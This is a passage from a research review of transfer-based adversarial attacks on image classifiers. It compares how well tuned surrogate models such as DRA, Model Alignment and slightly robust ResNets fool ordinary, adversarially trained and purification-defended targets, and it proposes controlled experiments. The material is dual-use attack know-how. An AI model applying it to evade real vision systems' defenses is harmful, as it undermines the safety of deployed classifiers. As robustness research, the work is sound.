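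| SENet | 24.8 | 93.9 | 16.8 | 15.5 | – | – |

The papers also disagree about CNNs. DRA fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 92.6% of the time in the original paper and 20.3% in the BMAT paper. In the BMAT paper, DRA was even slightly worse than the untuned surrogate against SENet, Visformer and Swin.

The BMAT paper's description of its experiments doesn't give a value for ε, so a smaller perturbation budget is one possible explanation. But a smaller budget should also weaken attacks crafted on the untuned surrogate, and their success rates are fairly similar across the three sources. The similarity on ViT is weak evidence, because plain PGD barely works there and would succeed only a few percent of the time at many budgets. The untuned rates on MobileNet-v2 are more informative, at 36.6% in the BMAT paper and 33.6% in the benchmark, which used ε = 16/255.

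Zhu and colleagues also found that DRA beat the other attacks at every perturbation budget ε they tested. Reducing ε should therefore lower DRA's success rate, but not below PGD's, so a different budget alone is unlikely to explain the conflict.

The transformers in the BMAT paper may have been harder to fool. VMI-FGSM, a momentum attack that uses gradients from nearby points, gave similar results on MobileNet-v2 in the BMAT paper (60.2%) and the benchmark (66.9%). But against ViT it reached only 10.7% in the BMAT paper, compared with 31.9% in the benchmark. Different versions of ViT or a somewhat smaller budget could cause such a gap. Transformers that were harder to fool would explain part of DRA's poor result on ViT, but not the 72-point difference on Inception-ResNet-v2.

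The choice of attack doesn't explain the conflict either. The BMAT paper and the original paper both ran PGD on the DRA surrogate, and Zhu and colleagues found that adding momentum made little difference.

The surrogate itself is therefore the most likely cause. The BMAT paper doesn't say which DRA weights the researchers used or how they obtained them. They probably didn't attack the untuned network by mistake, because DRA raised success against MobileNet-v2 by 20 points and roughly doubled or tripled it against three adversarially trained targets. A different λ, a shorter tuning run or a mismatch in image scaling could have weakened the surrogate. None of the three sources tests these possibilities.

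The BMAT paper also reports inconsistent baselines without explaining why. Ten-step PGD on the untuned ResNet-50 averages 20.1% against the CNN targets in one table and 10.9% in another, so the experimental conditions may have changed between tables. The paper reports the DRA results without an untuned PGD result alongside them, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

On balance, the benchmark and the original paper are more convincing than the BMAT paper. They come from separate teams and both show gains of more than 50 points on ViT, whereas the BMAT researchers included DRA only as a baseline for their own method. But the benchmark's rate on ViT is 17 points higher than the original paper's, and the size of DRA's advantage will remain uncertain until someone reproduces both the high and low results with known weights.

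### A test that would settle the question

A small experiment could settle the conflict over DRA. Researchers could first measure the clean-image accuracy of one published DRA surrogate. Zhu and colleagues reported 61.06% for the tuned ResNet-50, so a very different figure would mean the weights or image scaling were wrong. They could then use the tuned and untuned networks to attack the same targets at several perturbation budgets (ε), such as 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. If DRA fell below PGD at a small budget, ε would explain more of the conflict than the current evidence suggests.

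The broader question of unseen architectures needs a stricter design. It would divide the models into three groups by family:

- Tuning models, such as ResNets and DenseNets, which may serve as the surrogate, training models or witnesses.
- Validation models, such as Inception networks and MobileNets, on which researchers choose λ, the number of epochs and all other settings.
- Test models, such as ViTs and Swin transformers, which they attack only once, after fixing those settings.

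Researchers would then repeat the test with the families in different groups to see whether a method works only from CNNs to transformers or only in the other direction. Networks like Visformer need their own group because they combine convolutions with attention, and success on them could come from either part.

Each method also needs several tuning runs with different random seeds. With 1,000 images and a success rate near 60%, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and variation between tuning runs adds to that. GRA's lead of 3.8 points over Model Alignment on transformers could therefore change with another tuning run. Five tuning runs of DRA, however, would take about 800 hours on the graphics card that Zhu and colleagues used.

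Researchers should run every attack on both the tuned and untuned versions of the same surrogate to separate the effect of tuning from that of the attack. If, for example, tuning added 30 points under MI-FGSM but only two under GRA, the attacker could skip the tuning and use the better attack, GRA.

The test models should also be more recent. The newest architectures among the benchmark's normally trained targets date from 2021, so its results may not apply to newer classifiers or to multimodal models, which process both images and text. The closest test in these papers is Zhu and colleagues' attack on Google Cloud Vision, whose architecture they did not know. DRA's success there shows that the gain can carry over to a real system, but that system could have been a CNN, a transformer or something else.

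Finally, the test should include models with different architectures but the same training recipe. The CNNs and transformers in Ma and colleagues' study of Model Alignment differed in both, so if a surrogate's adversarial examples failed to transfer to a ViT, the cause could be either the architecture or the training recipe.

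## Do the gains carry over to models trained in other ways?

Two networks with the same architecture can respond differently to the same adversarial image if they were trained differently. For example, a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, on stylized photographs or with newer augmentations has different weights from an ordinary ResNet-50, and so different input gradients. Tuning a surrogate on ordinary images, or with ordinary classifiers, may not bring its gradients any closer to those of such a model.

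### Training recipes and added defenses

Standard adversarial training makes adversarial examples by attacking the model being trained. Ensemble adversarial training makes some of them by attacking other, fixed networks, usually with single-step attacks. Each method produces one classifier with unusual weights. Two milder methods change only the training images. Stylized-ImageNet gives photographs the textures of paintings, so the model has to rely on shape, and AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each photograph.

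Other defenses leave the classifier unchanged and add a step before it. Diffusion purification (DiffPure) adds random noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it. HGD and NRP are networks trained to clean perturbed images. Randomized smoothing belongs partly to both groups. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer, but this works well only if the developer also trained the classifier on noisy images.

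An added defense removes part of the perturbation, while a different training recipe changes the target model's gradients, which the surrogate has to match. A tuned surrogate could therefore do well against one and badly against the other.

### Robust targets in the original papers

Qin and colleagues attacked three ImageNet classifiers trained with ensemble adversarial training: two versions of Inception-v3, called ens3 and ens4, and one Inception-ResNet-v2. The table shows success rates in percent at ε = 15/255. Each cell gives the best baseline's rate first, then the Meta-Surrogate Model's.

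| Training models | Inception-v3 (ens3) | Inception-v3 (ens4) | Inception-ResNet-v2 (ens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 29.3 / 67.7 | 27.7 / 39.3 | 14.9 / 26.1 |
| Inception-v4 | 39.2 / 61.7 | 35.9 / 38.2 | 22.0 / 29.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 45.2 / 23.5 | 38.8 / 19.4 | 32.9 / 17.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 48.0 / 53.0 | 43.7 / 59.2 | 30.4 / 56.3 |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 | 71.1 / 75.5 | 67.4 / 79.7 | 60.8 / 79.0 |

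The gains carried over in every row except the one for Inception-ResNet-v2, where the method also failed against ordinary targets. With ResNet-152 as the training model, the surrogate did better on robust targets than on ordinary ones. It lost to the best baseline on ordinary Inception-v3 but beat the baseline on both robust versions.

The first row shows that a detail of the target's training can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. The ens3 and ens4 targets have the same architecture, but their adversarial training images came from different networks. The baseline fooled them about equally often, while the Meta-Surrogate Model fooled one 67.7% of the time and the other 39.3%.

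The CIFAR-10 results look even more favorable, but the three adversarially trained targets were barely robust. At ε = 15/255, attacks made on the Meta-Surrogate Model fooled them 96.5% to 98.4% of the time, two to four points more than AEG, the strongest baseline. To train these targets, Qin and colleagues used an ordinary model to make one single-step adversarial example per training image, and then trained on those fixed examples. They made the examples with ε = 3/255, a fifth of the attack budget. Plain PGD on the untuned models fooled the three targets 63% to 68% of the time, more often than it fooled four of the five ordinary targets. The three targets also shared their architectures with training models, which probably made them easier to fool.

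Zhu and colleagues test the recipe more cleanly, because all their robust targets are ResNet-50s and a ResNet-50 surrogate differs from them only in training. The table gives success rates in percent at ε = 16/255. "Best other" is the best of three other attacks on the standard surrogate, and TTP is the method that trains a generator for each target class.

| Target's training | PGD | Best other | DRA | TTP, targeted | DRA, targeted |
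|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized-ImageNet | 34.4 | 57.0 | 98.1 | 57.8 | 88.6 |
| Stylized and natural images | 84.3 | 96.2 | 98.9 | 93.0 | 97.4 |
| AugMix | 39.6 | 72.6 | 98.3 | 88.8 | 92.2 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean budget 0.05 | 24.4 | 61.8 | 98.7 | 75.0 | 94.9 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean budget 0.1 | 12.7 | 46.4 | 98.5 | 7.6 | 59.4 |
| Adversarial, per-pixel budget 0.5 | 3.6 | 27.5 | 88.9 | 14.2 | 67.0 |
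| Adversarial, per-pixel budget 1 | 2.9 | 17.9 | 63.2 | 1.2 | 24.2 |

With the untuned surrogate, changing the target's training method could reduce transfer more than changing its architecture. Plain PGD fooled the AugMix ResNet-50 39.6% of the time and an ordinary VGG19 53.0% of the time. DRA almost erased the difference, succeeding at least 98% of the time against every target not trained to resist per-pixel perturbations.

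The adversarially trained targets were trained against much smaller attacks. The paper gives no unit for their per-pixel budgets of 0.5 and 1, but they must be fractions of 255, because a budget of 1 would allow any image at all if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The attack could change each pixel value by 16/255, which is 32 or 16 times as much as the targets had seen in training. The gap is even wider for the targets trained with Euclidean budgets of 0.05 or 0.1. Changing all 150,528 pixel values by 16/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 24, hundreds of times those budgets.

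DRA's success rate fell from 88.9% to 63.2% when the target model's adversarial training budget rose from 0.5/255 to 1/255. Developers often train robust ImageNet models with a budget of 4/255, so DRA would probably do worse against those, though Zhu and colleagues didn't test any.

Tuned surrogates that perform similarly against ordinary targets can also differ widely against robust ones. Adversarial examples made with the DRA versions of DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201 both fooled ordinary Inception-v3 more than 95% of the time, but they fooled the most robust ResNet-50 only 66.6% and 33.1% of the time, respectively.

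Chen and colleagues tested Spatial Adversarial Alignment (SAA) against twelve defenses, using four aligned ResNet-50s together at ε = 16/255. Three of the defenses are ensemble-adversarially-trained networks, and most of the others process the image before classification. With MI-FGSM, the average success rate rose from 27.3% to 53.0%. The twelve results are not independent, because Chen and colleagues chose the ens3 version of Inception-v3 as the target model for the defenses.

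| Defense | MI-FGSM, untuned | MI-FGSM, SAA | Stronger attack, untuned | Stronger attack, SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (ens3) | 33.3 | 68.9 | 92.5 | 95.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 (ens) | 23.3 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 93.3 |
| HGD | 42.5 | 73.3 | 93.7 | 96.0 |
| DiffPure | 13.8 | 22.4 | 71.1 | 78.8 |
| NRP | 6.7 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 20.2 |

The stronger attack combines momentum, gradient smoothing and two kinds of image transformation. It averaged 81.5% across the twelve defenses without tuning and 85.9% with it, so improving the attack helped far more than tuning did. The paper doesn't say whether the untuned baseline was a single ResNet-50 or an ensemble of different architectures. It may have been a single network, because four ResNet-50s that differ only in their alignment are identical before alignment. In that case, the comparison is between one model and four.

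### The clean-error floor in the benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes an adversarially trained classifier and one with randomized smoothing. Attack success rates against these two can overstate transfer, because the benchmark also counts as successes any mistakes the target would make on unmodified inputs, and robust classifiers usually make more such mistakes.

With an untuned ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM score 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% on the adversarially trained target, but 54.6%, 36.5% and 57.9% on VGG-16. Because the attacks differ so much on VGG-16 and so little on the adversarially trained target, almost all of their "successes" on the latter are very likely images that it misclassifies even without an attack. The benchmark's targeted attacks support this reading. All but one succeeded against this target at most 0.3% of the time, and mistakes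 on clean images rarely produce the label that a targeted attack aims for.

Wang and colleagues don't report the clean accuracy of either target, so the floor has to be estimated from weak attacks. If a share f of the images is wrong from the start and stays wrong, an attack that scores s has fooled this share of the rest:

(s − f) / (1 − f)

Suppose the target mislabels 40 of 100 images when they are clean and 70 after they are altered. The attack has then fooled 30 of the 60 images it could have fooled, or 50%. The table gives percentages corrected this way, with I-FGSM's scores as the floor (39.7% for adversarial training and 26.2% for randomized smoothing).

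| Method | Adversarial training, published | Corrected | Randomized smoothing, published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, untuned | 40.6 | 1 | 27.4 | 2 |
| Meta-Transfer Attack | 40.4 | 1 | 26.4 | 0 |
| Model Alignment | 44.1 | 7 | 34.3 | 11 |
| Dark Surrogate Model | 45.0 | 9 | 33.7 | 10 |
| AGS | 45.3 | 9 | 34.0 | 11 |
| PGN, untuned | 49.0 | 15 | 42.3 | 22 |
| Adversarial Weight Tuning | 50.5 | 18 | 44.9 | 25 |
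| OPS, untuned | 60.9 | 35 | 69.4 | 59 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 52 | 85.7 | 81 |

The true floor could be somewhat lower, because even a weak attack may fool the model on a few images. If the adversarially trained target's clean error were 35%, DRA's corrected rate would be 55% and the untuned MI-FGSM's would be 9%. The Meta-Transfer Attack would still show no gain.

After the correction, most tuned surrogates have little effect on these two targets. Model Alignment fooled the benchmark's ordinary CNNs about 90% of the time, but it fooled the adversarially trained target on only about 7% of the available images. Adversarial Weight Tuning did better, but its closest fixed-weight counterpart, PGN, came within three points of it on both targets.

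DRA is the clear exception. It scored higher than any other untargeted attack in the benchmark on both targets, well ahead of OPS, which had beaten it on ordinary models. Even in the BMAT paper, where DRA did poorly overall, it clearly helped against adversarially trained targets. Wang and colleagues don't report the perturbation budget used to train the benchmark's adversarially trained target.

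The Meta-Surrogate Model's lack of gain seems to contradict Qin and colleagues' results on robust Inception networks. But those networks were trained on attacks from a few fixed models, which is weaker preparation than training on repeated attacks against the model itself. The released surrogate may also be one of the less effective versions.

Added defenses were easier to defeat, at least when they relied on a denoiser. Against HGD, the untuned MI-FGSM scored 17.9%, the Meta-Transfer Attack 48.9% and Model Alignment 80.9%. One weak attack scored only 1.4% against HGD, so errors on clean inputs can explain very little of these scores. DiffPure was harder to defeat. The Meta-Transfer Attack gained only one point over the untuned 13.3% and Model Alignment gained ten, while Adversarial Weight Tuning reached 49.2% and DRA 75.3%. Against NRP, the Meta-Transfer Attack scored 55.9%, slightly below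 the untuned 58.5%, while DRA scored 86.4%.

### Does a large budget exaggerate transfer?

All the tests so far allow changes of 15/255 or 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that these limits are too permissive. A perturbation that large can damage the image's content, so that many models fail for different reasons and the attack appears to transfer.

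They propose four stricter controls:

- Reduce the budget for untargeted attacks to 4/255.
- Run targeted attacks at 16/255, since general damage rarely produces one chosen label.
- Attack a robust model from an ordinary one of the same architecture, and the reverse.
- Count only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly when clean.

Adversarial Weight Tuning is the only attack tested that tunes its surrogate. Using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B an average of 50.2% of the time at 16/255, compared with 6.2% for plain PGD. At 4/255 the rates were 8.1% and 2.8%, so its lead shrank from 44 points to about five.

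Against a robust ResNet-50, with perturbations limited to 4/255, Adversarial Weight Tuning succeeded on 10 of 500 images (2.0%) and plain PGD on 2 (0.4%). OPS, the strongest attack on ordinary models in this study, reached 2.2%. Even PGD with full access to the robust model succeeded on only 32.2%, so there was limited room for any attack to succeed.

These numbers don't prove that damage to the image explains success at 16/255, because any attack weakens with a quarter of the budget, including one that exploits weaknesses the models share. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control, because if it fooled few models, general damage could not explain much of the success. The targeted results for Adversarial Weight Tuning don't settle the question either. It never produced the chosen label on another model, but even on the surrogate's own network it did so for only 13.6% of images.

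DRA's targeted results partly address the warning. On the ResNet-50 trained with a per-pixel budget of 1/255, DRA produced the chosen label for 24.2% of images, compared with 1.2% for TTP. A perturbation that merely degraded the image would not produce the chosen label that often. But neither Zhu and colleagues nor the benchmark reports DRA's success on robust targets at 4/255, which would show how much of its advantage remains.

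### Recipe or architecture?

The controls also allow a direct comparison of the two. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran plain PGD at 4/255 against the same robust ResNet-50 from four other models:

| Model attacked | Same architecture as the target? | Adversarially trained? | Success on the robust ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Yes | No | 0.4 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-B | No | Yes | 6.8 |
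| Robust Swin-B | No | Yes | 7.0 |
| Robust ViT-B | No | Yes | 7.4 |

Adversarial examples made on a robust transformer transferred to the robust CNN much better than those made on an ordinary network with the same architecture as the CNN. Transfer to the other robust targets was less consistent. The robust ConvNeXt-B, for instance, resisted at least 97% of the examples made on each of the other three robust models, though it also resisted most direct attacks.

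The researchers conclude that defenses with the same aim share weaknesses, so an attack that breaks a public model may also work on private ones. To find the cause, they used the input gradient to mark each pixel as positive, negative or insensitive, and compared these maps between models. Maps from robust classifiers concentrated on the object in the image, while those from ordinary classifiers were scattered. However, the researchers treated any gradient below a fixed threshold as zero, and robust models have smaller gradients, so the threshold may account for part of the difference.

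Purifiers seemed to share weaknesses even more strongly. The researchers attacked a classifier through one diffusion purifier, averaging the gradient over several random runs, and achieved an average success rate of 80.4% against eight other purifiers at 4/255. But all the purifiers protected the same ResNet-50 classifier, and the attacker had full access to it. The result shows that an attack can transfer between purifiers, but leaves open whether a surrogate would work when the classifier is hidden as well.

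This makes guessing the target's training recipe as important for an attacker as guessing its model family. None of the tuning methods tested here used a robust classifier as a training model or witness, so their failure on adversarially trained targets may be due more to that choice than to tuning in general.

### A change as small as the learning rate

A target can resist transfer without adversarial training. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, trained ResNet-18 targets on CIFAR-10, varying one setting at a time. They attacked these targets with adversarial examples made on ten ordinary models of various architectures, at ε = 8/255. The last column is for an attacker who can instead send the target up to 500 queries.

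| Target's learning rate | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under transfer attack (%) | Accuracy under query attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |

Lowering the target's learning rate a thousandfold raised its accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 48%, but reduced its accuracy on clean images by 12 points. The attack still caused errors on at least 42% of the images the target had classified correctly. Smaller weight decay and larger batches also helped against transfer. The same changes mostly made the target more vulnerable to query-based attacks, so a defender can't simply choose the lowest learning rate.

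Splitting the training data also had a large effect. An ensemble that averaged the logits of seven networks, each trained on the whole dataset at the default rate, had 0% accuracy under the transfer attack. When each network trained on a separate part of the data, the ensemble had 63% accuracy under the attack, but its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 86%.

Zimmer and Karame attribute the learning-rate effect to the smoothness of the loss. A low rate lets the weights settle in a sharp, narrow region of the loss, which also makes the loss change more abruptly with the pixels. The target's gradients then become less similar to those of ordinary surrogates. Gubri and colleagues similarly found that a surrogate gets worse once its weights enter such a region.

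The formal argument is weaker than the measurements. It uses an upper bound on the probability of transfer, which the paper says falls as the target becomes less smooth. But in the formula, a less smooth target raises the bound, and only a drop in gradient similarity lowers it. The theory therefore does not establish which effect is larger. In the experiments, transfer fell, at least for this attack.

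The attack used ordinary surrogates, so this study doesn't show whether tuning them would restore the transferability lost to the low learning rate. DRA might be less affected by the target's settings because it tries to follow the data instead of any one model's gradients. Model Alignment and the Meta-Transfer Attack, however, learn from networks with ordinary settings and could lose much of their benefit.

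### Recipes that remain untested

The largest gap in the evidence concerns pretraining data. Many current classifiers first learn from captioned images or from an image collection much bigger than ImageNet. None of the papers discussed here reports testing a tuned surrogate against two targets that share an architecture but differ in pretraining data. Some of the vision transformers in their experiments may have had such pretraining, but they also differ from the CNN targets in architecture. DRA often fooled Google Cloud Vision, but that system's training recipe is unknown.

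Modern augmentation is nearly as neglected. Wang and colleagues note that newer ResNet weights in torchvision, a standard library of pretrained models, were trained with stronger augmentation and are more robust, and they recommend using these weights in future evaluations. Zhu and colleagues took their standard ResNet-50 from a 2021 release of PyTorch that predates the update. Their target model trained with AugMix is the closest available test of a newer recipe. DRA's attacks transferred to it easily, but AugMix is only one ingredient of current training.

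A direct test would take little compute and no further training. Researchers could save one set of adversarial images from a tuned surrogate and one from the untuned network, then run both on the old and new weights of the same ResNet-50. Any change in the gain from tuning would come from the target's training recipe.

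## What changes in a tuned surrogate, and would simple smoothing do the same?

There are three main explanations for why tuning improves transfer. It may make the surrogate's loss smoother, turn its input gradients toward those of the targets, or make the surrogate rely on features that many models share.

If smoothness is enough, any training method that smooths the surrogate as much as tuning does should improve transfer as much, and the attacker needs neither a witness model nor a special loss. If gradient direction matters, tuning should make the surrogate's gradients more similar to those of models not used in the tuning, and attacks from two equally smooth surrogates could transfer very differently. If shared features are the cause, an attack that changes the surrogate's internal features should change the target's similarly. That would help targeted attacks most, because the target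 has to assign the perturbed input to the same class as the surrogate does.

These explanations overlap. Networks that use the same features tend to have similar gradients, and smoothing a network may make it drop features that other networks don't use.

### Measurements on aligned surrogates

Ma and colleagues measured how Model Alignment changes the gradient norm and Hessian eigenvalue of two surrogates, a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18 as its witness and a ViT-B/16 with the smallest ViT as its witness. The gradient norm is the Euclidean length of the input gradient, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. The Hessian eigenvalue measures the loss's curvature in the direction where it curves most.

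| Measurement | ResNet-50 before | ResNet-50 after | ViT-B/16 before | ViT-B/16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, clean images | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.060 | 0.029 |
| Gradient norm, images with random noise | 0.057 | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.029 |
| Gradient norm, images attacked with PGD | 0.453 | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.055 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue, clean images | 4.16 | 1.25 | – | – |
| KL divergence from the witness | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
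| Same label as the witness (%) | 80.7 | 82.4 | 78.9 | 85.0 |
| Cosine similarity to the witness's gradient | 0.043 | 0.096 | 0.026 | 0.063 |

Both surrogates became smoother, but a smaller gradient does not by itself change an attack that uses only the gradient's signs, because halving every entry leaves the signs unchanged. Curvature could matter more, since it describes how the gradient changes as the attack moves the image. On clean images, ResNet-50's largest eigenvalue fell by 70% and its gradient norm by 43%, so curvature fell even relative to the size of the gradient.

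Even that could leave the attack's direction unchanged. ResNet-50 uses ReLU activations, so close to any one image its class scores are linear in the pixels, and the loss curves only because it is a nonlinear function of the scores. With two classes, a network with a less steep margin and the same confidence would have smaller gradients and less curvature, but the gradient signs used by the attack would be the same. A more direct test would compare the signs of the gradient at the start and end of an attack.

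Smoothness also can't explain which targets benefit. With the smallest ViT as its witness, transfer from ViT-B/16 rose by 35 to 52 percentage points against three plain ViTs but only 8 to 11 against CNNs, though the surrogate was equally smooth in both cases. When ResNet-50 was trained to imitate ViT-B/16 in the same study, transfer fell against every target, although soft labels usually smooth a network. Ma and colleagues did not publish gradient norms for that pair, so it remains possible that this witness did not smooth the surrogate.

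The cosine similarity between the gradients of ResNet-50 and its witness more than doubled, but only to 0.096, an angle of about 84 degrees. By the first-order estimate, a step along the surrogate's gradient would do less than 10% as much damage to the witness as the best step of the same Euclidean length. The similarity is still far above chance, because two random directions in an image with 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.003.

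Ma and colleagues compared the surrogate with the witness it had learned to imitate. Spatial Adversarial Alignment also brought the surrogate's features closer to the witness's, except where the two networks started out identical. These results confirm that fine-tuning had the effect its loss was designed to produce, but they don't show that the surrogate became more similar to an unseen target, which is what an attacker needs.

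The evidence for shared features is that the perturbations shift toward low frequencies, which Ma and colleagues measured with a discrete cosine transform. Earlier research linked low frequencies to features that are meaningful to people, but the link is indirect. The analysis compares only original and aligned networks, so it doesn't show whether another way of smoothing the surrogate would cause the same shift.

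### Slightly robust surrogates

Mild adversarial training is one such way. If an attack may move an image by a Euclidean distance of at most b, then to first order the worst loss it can cause is

L(θ, x, y) + b · ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₂

Training against such attacks therefore penalizes the gradient norm. DRA's loss includes a similar penalty, so fine-tuning with DRA may affect the network in much the same way as mild adversarial training.

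Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested how much adversarial training is best for a surrogate. They ran targeted attacks with ε = 16/255 on ResNet-50 models that other researchers had trained with budgets b from 0 to 5. The attacks used 300 steps with momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing. The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples for which each target predicted the chosen label, using the loss function that worked best on the ordinary surrogate.

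| Target | Ordinary surrogate | b = 0.1 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

Making the surrogate robust to a budget of just b = 0.1, far smaller than the attack budget, nearly doubled the attack's success rate against VGG16 and raised it from 3.9% to 33.4% against the ViT. Attacks worked best against CNN targets at about b = 0.1, and against the two transformers with a more robust surrogate.

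The last two rows also partly test the effect of the target's pretraining, which research on tuned surrogates has largely left out. Both targets use the ViT-B/32 architecture, but CLIP learned to match images with captions instead of predicting ImageNet labels. CLIP was harder to fool with every surrogate, though the gap narrowed as the surrogate became more robust, from 22 points at b = 0.1 to nine at b = 1.

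Springer and colleagues then tested the shared-features explanation on unseen targets. They altered one image until it produced the same response in the surrogate's last inner layer as a second, unrelated image, and checked whether the two images also produced similar responses in the target's last inner layer. Averaged over 9,900 pairs, the cosine similarity between the two responses in the ViT rose from 0.066 with the ordinary surrogate to 0.206 with b = 0.5, then fell to 0.086 with b = 5. The pattern was similar in all twelve targets.

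This is better evidence for shared features than similarity to a witness, because the targets had no part in the surrogate's training. But it doesn't rule out smoothness as the explanation. Altering an image to match a set of features is itself a transfer attack, so a surrogate with smoother or better-directed gradients could score higher for that reason alone.

### Why only a little robustness helps

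Zhang and colleagues found that more adversarial training improves a surrogate only up to a point, so smoothness is not all that matters. As the training budget grew, the largest Hessian eigenvalue dropped quickly and then leveled off, while the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradients and those of ordinary targets kept falling. Transfer rose while the surrogate was rapidly becoming smoother, then fell once further training added little smoothness.

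They suggest that adversarial training reduces gradient similarity because it changes the training data. Adversarial images can lie outside the region natural images occupy, so the surrogate learns from a different distribution than the target. They tested this with augmentations, and found that Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing all made the surrogate's gradients less similar to the targets'. Label smoothing also made the surrogate smoother, but its attacks still transferred worse than those from an ordinary network.

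Zhang and colleagues also compared methods that smooth the surrogate without changing its training data. Two penalize how fast the loss or the class scores change with the pixels. Another, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), looks for weights in a flat region of the loss, as Adversarial Weight Tuning and MBA do. The table gives average success rates, in percent, for untargeted PGD at ε = 8/255 against four ordinary CNNs on each dataset. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

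| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.1 | 27.1 |
| Mild adversarial training | 86.9 | 58.1 |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 95.0 | 67.9 |
| Penalty on the class-score gradients | 94.1 | 69.8 |
| SAM | 97.1 | 52.1 |
| SAM and the class-score penalty | 98.4 | 77.3 |

A plain gradient penalty, which uses no witness and no model of the data distribution, raised success on ImageNette from 27% to 68%. That is much of what an attacker could hope for from a more complex method, but results with the penalty varied considerably between training runs.

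SAM is the best evidence that direction matters too. On CIFAR-10, it produced less smooth surrogates than either gradient penalty, but attacks made on them transferred better. Compared with an ordinary network, the SAM surrogates also had gradients more similar to those of every other kind of model in the study. At the smaller attack budget of 4/255, the loss-gradient penalty reduced success against DenseNet-121 from 70.7% to 63.7%, while SAM raised it to 88.5%. Gubri and colleagues also found that SAM surrogates beat early-stopped ones by up to 28.8 percentage points.

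These targets are all CNNs with ordinary training, so the ranking may not hold for transformers or robust models.

### DRA compared with a slightly robust network

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) directly compares a slightly robust ResNet-50 from Springer and colleagues' method with a DRA ResNet-50 in its benchmark, TA-Bench. Both models come from their developers' public code repositories. The plain attack is I-FGSM. The stronger one adds momentum, noise, and random resizing and shifting, and it randomly drops patches of the perturbation. The table gives the targets' average accuracy in percent, so lower is better for the attacker.

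| Targets | ε | Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Slightly robust | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine main targets | 16/255 | Plain | 77.0 | 15.2 | 13.4 |
| Nine main targets | 16/255 | Stronger | 15.3 | 9.7 | 14.7 |
| Nine main targets | 8/255 | Plain | 87.8 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Nine main targets | 8/255 | Stronger | 35.7 | 43.0 | 51.1 |
| Fifteen other targets | 8/255 | Plain | 90.0 | 63.9 | 65.8 |
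| Fifteen other targets | 8/255 | Stronger | 52.4 | 62.1 | 68.8 |
| Three robust targets | 8/255 | Plain | 95.6 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| Three robust targets | 8/255 | Stronger | 94.2 | 86.4 | 88.3 |

With the plain attack, the DRA surrogate and the mildly adversarially trained one were within two points of each other in every test. Adversarial examples from both transferred far better than those from the ordinary network to ordinary targets, including transformers and recent CNNs. Mild adversarial training therefore gave nearly all of DRA's advantage in these tests, without estimating anything about the data distribution.

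With the stronger attack, the slightly robust network did better than DRA throughout. At ε = 8/255, both did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 against ordinary targets. One possible reason is that random changes to the image already average out the sharpest features of the surrogate's loss, so a smoother surrogate helps less. Any loss of gradient similarity would then hurt more than the extra smoothness helps. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation.

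The result doesn't apply to every form of tuning. Under the stronger attack at ε = 8/255, LGV reduced the nine main targets' accuracy to 31.8% and MBA to 27.1%, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Both methods did worse than DRA under the plain attack, so a ranking based on plain PGD or I-FGSM can reverse under a stronger attack.

TA-Bench also provides evidence on the conflicting reports about DRA. At ε = 16/255, the plain attack on the DRA surrogate fooled the nine main targets about 87% of the time, which supports the high success rates in the original paper and the 2026 benchmark. But against strongly defended models at half that budget, 8/255, the plain attack did only four points better with the DRA surrogate than with the ordinary one.

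TA-Bench tests only untargeted attacks. DRA may keep some advantage in targeted ones, but the evidence is indirect. At ε = 16/255, DRA's targeted success rate was 94.2% against DenseNet-121 and 75.9% against Inception-v3, compared with 84.0% and 73.1% for the slightly robust surrogate with b = 0.1. These results come from two studies that used different target classes and attacks, so a difference this small is not conclusive.

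A stricter control would fine-tune the same ResNet-50 separately with DRA's full loss, with only its gradient-norm term, and with mild adversarial training, then compare versions that are equally smooth. If the full-loss version's gradients were still more similar to those of unseen targets, the data distribution would have contributed something beyond smoothness.

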